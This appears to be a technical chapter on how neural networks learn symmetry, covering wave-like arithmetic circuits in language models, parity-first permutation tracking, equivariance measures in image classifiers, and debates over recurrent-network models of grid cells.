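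### Rules of thumb

Waves may also be the wrong description of how the model adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Nikankin and colleagues (2024) claim language models do arithmetic with heuristics held in particular neurons rather than with a definite algorithm. If that is right, we can predict much less from the group, because a set of heuristics need not work for every sum.

GPT-J correctly adds two numbers below 100 in 80.5 percent of cases. That rules out exact shift symmetry, which would make every answer right or every answer wrong. But we can't tell from overall accuracy whether the errors come from noisy waves or incomplete rules, because both would cause errors.

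Individual neurons are more informative. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2 percent of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that do most of its addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero cut it only to 86 percent.

Each neuron multiplies two values, which can come from different inputs. For questions about hours, one neuron's first value is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is active when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by five. On its own, this neuron acts as a rule of thumb that favours answers with remainder 1 when both conditions hold.

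The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each of the six periods, and each neuron's output is a vector in the plane of its group's wave. When the model adds 4 hours to 18:00, the vectors in a group add up to one that points at the angle for 22. The groups also have fewer than five neurons on average, which is too few for a table of separate rules, since a complete table for last digits would need 100 entries, one for each pair of digits.

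The coset neurons in the S_5 networks were also unreliable individually, but their combined output was exact. The same neurons can therefore be described as "rules of thumb" individually and as "waves" together. Showing that a model has only rules of thumb would require showing that the neurons' outputs do not add up to the right angle on addition problems the model gets wrong.

Removing a whole group of neurons gives another check. If the group carries the period-2 wave, the model should no longer be able to tell odd answers from even ones, but it should still get their approximate size right. When Feucht and colleagues set the two period-2 neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity, as the wave account predicts.

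### Tracking permutations by parity first

A model that reads a sequence of permutations and has to report the final arrangement can find its parity without composing the permutations. Since order matters in composition, we would expect from the group structure that the model combines neighbours in stages, which takes more layers as the sequence grows. But signs multiply in any order, so to find the parity the model only has to count the odd permutations and check whether the total is even. It can therefore compute the sign irrep in a fixed number of layers, but not the others.

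*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes an algorithm that exploits this difference. The model computes the parity of the result in one stage and works out the remaining information separately, by combining neighbours. For S_3, we can write this down exactly. Let r be a three-cycle and s a swap, so that every element has the form rⁱsᵖ, where p is its parity. Then

$$(r^{i}s^{p})(r^{j}s^{q})=r^{\,i+(-1)^{p}j}\,s^{\,p+q}.$$

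Once the model has computed the parities in S_3, it only has to add or subtract rotations modulo 3. In S_5 the remaining step is much harder, because the model has to multiply even permutations, and their order still matters.

Patching activations between two sequences can reveal the two stages. If the sequences have the same parity, only the second stage has to change, and the layers and positions that matter should look like those of a model that combines neighbours throughout. If the parities differ, the first stage has to change as well. The paper predicts that, averaged over both kinds of pair, patching restores half of the accuracy in one region and all of it in another. A researcher who looked only at the average might mistake the first region for a circuit that works half the time.

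A simpler check is to look at the parity of the model's wrong answers, which doesn't require access to the activations. For any question about S_5, 59 of the 119 wrong answers have the right parity, so a model that guessed among them without a parity shortcut would get the parity right about half the time. If nearly all of a model's errors have the right parity, it has learned the sign irrep but still fails on the rest of the group.

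## Learned symmetry in image networks and models of the brain's grid cells

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after we mirror it, turn it upside down or slide it sideways by half a pixel. But few photographs contain upside-down dogs, and a grid of pixels can't represent a half-pixel shift exactly. The symmetries of images are therefore approximate, and a network trained on photographs is more likely to learn some of them than others.

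### Undoing a transformation inside the network

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether transforming a picture changes a network's features in a simple way. If φ(x) is the list of features for an image x and g is a transformation, they looked for a matrix M_g with

$$\varphi(gx)\approx M_g\,\varphi(x)$$

for every image. Some map from φ(x) to φ(gx) exists whenever the features preserve everything in the image, so the substantive claim is that a single linear map works for all images.

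Lenc and Vedaldi tested AlexNet, a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. Each filter produces a channel that records where its feature occurs. For a quarter-turn, the learned map M_g moves every position to its new place and then mixes the channels. They transformed the input image, applied M_g at one layer to compensate, and let the remaining layers classify the result.

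AlexNet normally misclassifies 43 percent of the test photographs. Rotating the photographs by a quarter-turn without compensation raises the error to 75 percent. Compensating for the rotation at the first convolutional layer lowers the error to 44 percent, while compensating at the fifth lowers it to 53 percent.

The evidence for linear structure is weaker in the later layers, where maps trained to restore the right labels gave the best results. Maps trained to reproduce the features came closer to the real features but led to more classification errors. A low classification error at layer 5 therefore shows that a linear map can realign the information the classifier uses, but not that the transformation acts linearly on the whole layer.

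The learned maps also reveal which channels a transformation leaves alone, apart from moving positions:

| Convolutional layer | Left–right mirroring | Upside-down flip | Quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 55% | 44% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% | 31% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 18% | 22% |

The first layer treats the two flips alike, but by the fifth layer they differ enormously.

### An upright world

The likely reason is gravity. Mirroring a photograph from left to right usually gives another plausible photograph, while turning it upside down rarely does. Rotation is a symmetry of the labels, because a rotated dog is still a dog, but not of the training data. Small patches of edge and texture occur at many angles, so the data are more symmetric at the scale of an early layer's features than at the scale of a late layer that responds to whole heads. The task can also break the symmetry. Pashakhanloo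 and Zavatone-Veth point out that upright and sideways may mean different things in a recognition task.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found the same pattern by examining individual neurons in InceptionV1, another convolutional network trained on photographs (*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, 2020). Its early layers contain families of neurons that detect the same feature at different angles. One family has ten curve detectors. Rotating the image by a tenth of a full turn makes each detector respond roughly as its neighbour did before, so C_10 acts on the family by permuting neurons.

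Other families of detectors repeat after less than a full turn. A line looks the same after a half-turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees. Some detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Turning such a detector by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its hues, so eight hues and eight orientations would give 32 different detectors instead of 64. The sizes of ρ-sets followed the same rule.

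In the middle layers, rotated families become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as one detector for dog snouts pointing left and another for snouts pointing right.

The weights follow the symmetry as well. If T rotates every feature in a family, then

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

at least approximately. For detectors spaced around a circle, the weight therefore depends only on the angle between them, as in any linear layer that respects the shifts of a cyclic group. In one circuit, each later curve detector is excited by earlier detectors with the same orientation and inhibited by those with the opposite one, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates along with them. Olah and colleagues chose these detectors because their weights were clean, so the example doesn't tell us how exact the pattern is elsewhere.

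They also tested a prediction by training a new network whose architecture forced half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. It learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. The architecture guaranteed the copies, so the prediction was about which features would have them. That prediction could have failed, but its success is modest because the comparison was visual and the untuned network classified images very badly.

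### What a missing family member means

Some families have what Olah and colleagues call "holes", where one of the expected copies is absent. In the S_5 networks, a missing pair of ρ-set vectors meant that the proposed circuit was incomplete. In an image network, a hole has several possible explanations:

- The feature looks the same after a smaller turn than the researcher assumed, so nothing is missing.
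- The training images rarely contained the feature at that angle, so the network lost little by not learning it.
- The copy exists in another layer or as a combination of neurons. Detectors for small and large circles, for instance, usually sit in different layers.
- The network really does treat that orientation differently.

Showing the network the missing pattern would help distinguish these cases. If a linear combination of neurons responds selectively to the pattern, the copy is present in another form. Retraining on randomly rotated photographs would test whether the data caused the hole. If so, the hole should tend to fill.

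Finding families by eye is slow. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, automated the search by applying a known transformation and looking for channels that match themselves or one another. They found that networks learned more equivariance when they were trained on transformed copies of images, had less capacity or were convolutional. With hundreds of channels, some match will look good by chance, so this kind of search needs the same baseline from untrained networks as the earlier search over relabellings.

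The search is simple for mirroring because its group has only two elements, so every family has one or two members. Shahverdi and colleagues examined the 64 first-layer filters of small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. In the tanh networks, filters were typically symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. These are the options their theorem about layer-by-layer equivariance allows for tanh.

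With GELU, many filters instead had a partner that was the same filter with its sign reversed, and such pairs can bypass the activation function. A researcher who searched only for mirrored partners would find many missing, even though the network as a whole respects mirroring. In another network, two of eight attention heads swapped patterns when the image was mirrored, while most of the others mirrored their own. Since training rewarded mirror symmetry, we can't tell from these networks whether ordinary training would have produced it.

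### The Lie derivative

Rotations and translations of a real scene are continuous, and one can measure equivariance by applying a very small one. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) transform the input by a small amount t, undo the corresponding transformation of the output, and measure how fast the result drifts:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}\rho_{\text{out}}(g_t)^{-1}f\big(\rho_{\text{in}}(g_t)\,x\big),\qquad \mathrm{LEE}(f)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert\mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2}{d}$$

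Here g_t is the transformation, d is the number of outputs, and LEE stands for local equivariance error. A classifier's output should not change when the image slides, so its Lie derivative is how quickly the scores change as the image starts to slide. By the chain rule, the total is a sum of one term per layer, so the measure also shows which layers the error comes from.

Gruver and colleagues measured translation error in 410 trained image classifiers and found that more accurate models had lower error. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention. This was surprising because convolutional networks are designed to respect translation.

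This happens because convolution respects shifts by whole pixels, but real objects can move by fractions of a pixel. Take a row of 8 pixels and a striped pattern with 5 cycles across it. This pattern has the same values at the 8 pixels as one with 3 cycles, because cos(2π·5x/8) = cos(2π·3x/8) at every whole number x. If the real pattern slides half a pixel to the right, the 3-cycle pattern in the pixels moves 5/6 of a pixel to the left. If the real pattern slides one whole pixel to the right, the sampled values also shift one pixel to the right.

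Engineers call this aliasing. Reducing an image's resolution causes it, and activation functions can too. For example, squaring a wave doubles its frequency, and ReLU adds a series of higher frequencies, some too high for the pixels to represent. Aliasing breaks the continuous group of shifts but not the finite group of whole-pixel shifts, which an activation function respects exactly if it treats every pixel alike. A network can therefore pass a symmetry test that uses whole-pixel shifts and fail one that uses continuous shifts.

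In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from reducing resolution and from activation functions. In the vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. For one convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for translation, which also suggests aliasing as a common cause.

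Changing the architecture to reduce aliasing improved equivariance less than using more data, larger models or better training. One of the better training methods blended different photographs, which has no obvious connection with translation. The correlation between equivariance and accuracy is also partly automatic, as it was for the consistency measures on group tasks, because a half-pixel shift doesn't change the right answer. All types of model were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and least equivariant on medical images unlike any in the training data.

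Bruintjes and colleagues found that less capacity increased learned equivariance, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models did better on the Lie derivative. But Bruintjes and colleagues matched intermediate features, while the Lie derivative study measured outputs. A large network may have room for many asymmetric features that still combine into a stable output.

In hidden layers, the Lie derivative can give large errors for an exactly equivariant network if its features follow a different rule from the assumed one, the same problem seen with the point-cloud networks. CKA does not require an assumed rule, but Schlesinger and colleagues found that it does not detect aliasing, even when careless reduction of resolution raised the true equivariance error by 62 percent, from 0.134 to 0.217. Using CKA on six tasks, they found that training on transformed images made the last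 layer more equivariant in most cases. Colouring grey photographs was an exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

### Grid cells and the symmetry of space

Neuroscientists have used translation symmetry to explain grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals that were discovered in 2005. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. An animal's grid cells are grouped into a handful of modules with different lattice spacings. Cells in the same module share one lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell. There is strong evidence that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

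Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review attempts to derive this arrangement from first principles. Suppose g(x) is the activity of the neurons at position x, and a step Δx always updates it with the same matrix:

$$g(x+\Delta x)=W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

Taking two steps in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices, so W is a representation of the group of translations. The code must therefore consist of a small number of waves.

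As with modular addition, the symmetry doesn't determine which waves the neurons use. A neuron with a single wave would fire in parallel stripes rather than a hexagonal lattice. If the number of neurons isn't limited, the symmetry doesn't require them to be periodic either. Place cells, found in the hippocampus, typically fire around one or a few locations. A sheet of evenly spaced single-location cells also respects translation, since a step moves the activity from one cell to another. This is the spatial version of the lookup table for S_5. Place cells score better than grid cells on some natural measures of efficiency.

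Sorscher and colleagues proposed a more specific derivation, which both the review and their critics describe. They trained recurrent networks to turn a sequence of velocities into the activity of simulated place cells. Each of these cells had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, in the form of a wide Gaussian subtracted from a narrow one. The argument has three steps:

1. The similarity between the place-cell activity at two positions depends only on the displacement between them, so its eigenvectors are waves. The months of the year formed a circle for the same reason.
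2. Subtracting the surround suppresses the longest waves, so one intermediate wavelength dominates, in every direction equally.
3. Keeping the neurons' activity non-negative favours sets of three waves whose wave vectors add up to zero. If the wavelengths are equal, the directions must be 120 degrees apart, and the sum of the three waves is a hexagonal lattice.

The third step works because the product of three waves averages to zero over the plane unless their wave vectors sum to zero. Only the first step comes from translation symmetry. The other two depend on the shape of the simulated place cells and on a limit on the neurons' activity.

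### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, activation function, training method and form of the output. Most networks learned the task, with an error below 10 centimetres. Few had any units resembling grid cells, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score to count as having them.

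The proportion means little because it depends on which settings the team included, although they concentrated on settings known to favour grids. In the controlled comparisons, which are more informative, networks that output coordinates, or the activity of place cells with simple Gaussian tuning, did not form lattices. Lattices appeared reliably only when networks output the activity of one special kind of centre-surround cell.

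The papers that reported grids described this cell as a difference of two Gaussians with equal peaks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code instead normalised each Gaussian before subtracting. When they used equal peaks, the grids disappeared.

In two dimensions, a Gaussian with peak α and width σ has a total weight proportional to ασ². If the centre and surround have equal peaks but the surround is twice as wide, the surround has four times the weight, and the strongest component is uniform. Normalising the Gaussians makes their weights cancel, which removes the uniform component. Without normalisation, the centre's peak would have to be about four times the surround's for the weights to cancel.

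In a dense search around the favourable ratios, one run out of 1,086 did better than the networks with normalised cells. Its ratio was 3.57, close to four. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds failed, so the theory gives at best a necessary condition.

The same calculation gives a favoured wavelength of about 6.5 times the width of the centre. The programmer sets that width, so the spacing is not a prediction about the brain. In the experiments, wider cells did produce grids with wider spacing. Each network also formed only one module, whereas animals have several, and the spacings of neighbouring modules differ by a factor of about 1.4.

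Schaeffer and colleagues then gave the simulated place cells several firing fields and a range of widths, as real place cells do. The networks tracked position just as accurately, but the grids disappeared. The symmetry of space had not changed, so the hexagonal patterns must have depended on the symmetry of the outputs the researchers had chosen.

The strongest quantitative evidence for the other side comes from an earlier study, which reported that networks trained on the special place cells predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks scored well because their activity had many dimensions, which makes it easier to fit any data by linear regression. They found a correlation that supports this but call the evidence preliminary.

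### After the first rebuttal

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, and their critics answered it twice. Dorrell and Whittington find the need for fine-tuning interesting but not a decisive objection, since the brain might use the right settings. They think the place cells are the greater problem, because recordings from the hippocampus fit plain Gaussians better than Gaussians with an inhibitory surround.

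The review also reports that hexagonal lattices still form without path integration, the requirement to track movement, if the model keeps the special place cells and non-negative activity. However, the lattices' orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which real modules don't show. Adding path integration aligns them. This comparison is the best evidence for the symmetry argument, but it supports symmetry as an explanation only for the alignment within a module, not for the hexagons.

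| Feature of grid cells | Does translation symmetry predict it? | What else the successful models assume |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, shifted copies within a module | Largely, if the network must track movement | An objective that already favours lattices |
| Hexagons instead of stripes or single bumps | No | Special place cells or a distance-preserving code, usually with non-negative activity |
| The spacing of the lattice | No | A length scale set by the programmer |
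| Several modules | No | A reward for codes that need non-linear decoding |

Finding hexagons in a trained network therefore isn't enough to confirm the symmetry argument, because the hexagons also depend heavily on the assumptions in the last column.

Other assumptions can replace the special place cells. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) requires the code to preserve small distances, and hexagonal patterns emerge in a model that tracks position almost exactly for 30 steps. Schaeffer and other colleagues later obtained several aligned modules by combining path integration with non-negative activity and further objectives, including one that keeps the codes for different positions apart. Dorrell and Whittington, who proposed a key part of that objective, conclude that most of the field now agrees that the main ingredients are path integration,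 accurate coding of position and biological limits.

A network with convincing grid cells may not use them to track position. According to the review, two teams found that standard recurrent networks track position with a separate population of stripe-like units and can do so without their grid units. According to a later analysis, the network splits movement in the plane into two one-dimensional problems, each with its own ring of neurons, and combines the stripes into the grid units' hexagonal patterns to satisfy the place-cell objective. Each stripe pattern is a single wave, as the representation theory of translations predicts. In the brain, by contrast, measured connections fit a mechanism in which the grid cells themselves track position, with help from cells that also respond to the direction of movement. No network trained on the task has yet reproduced that mechanism.
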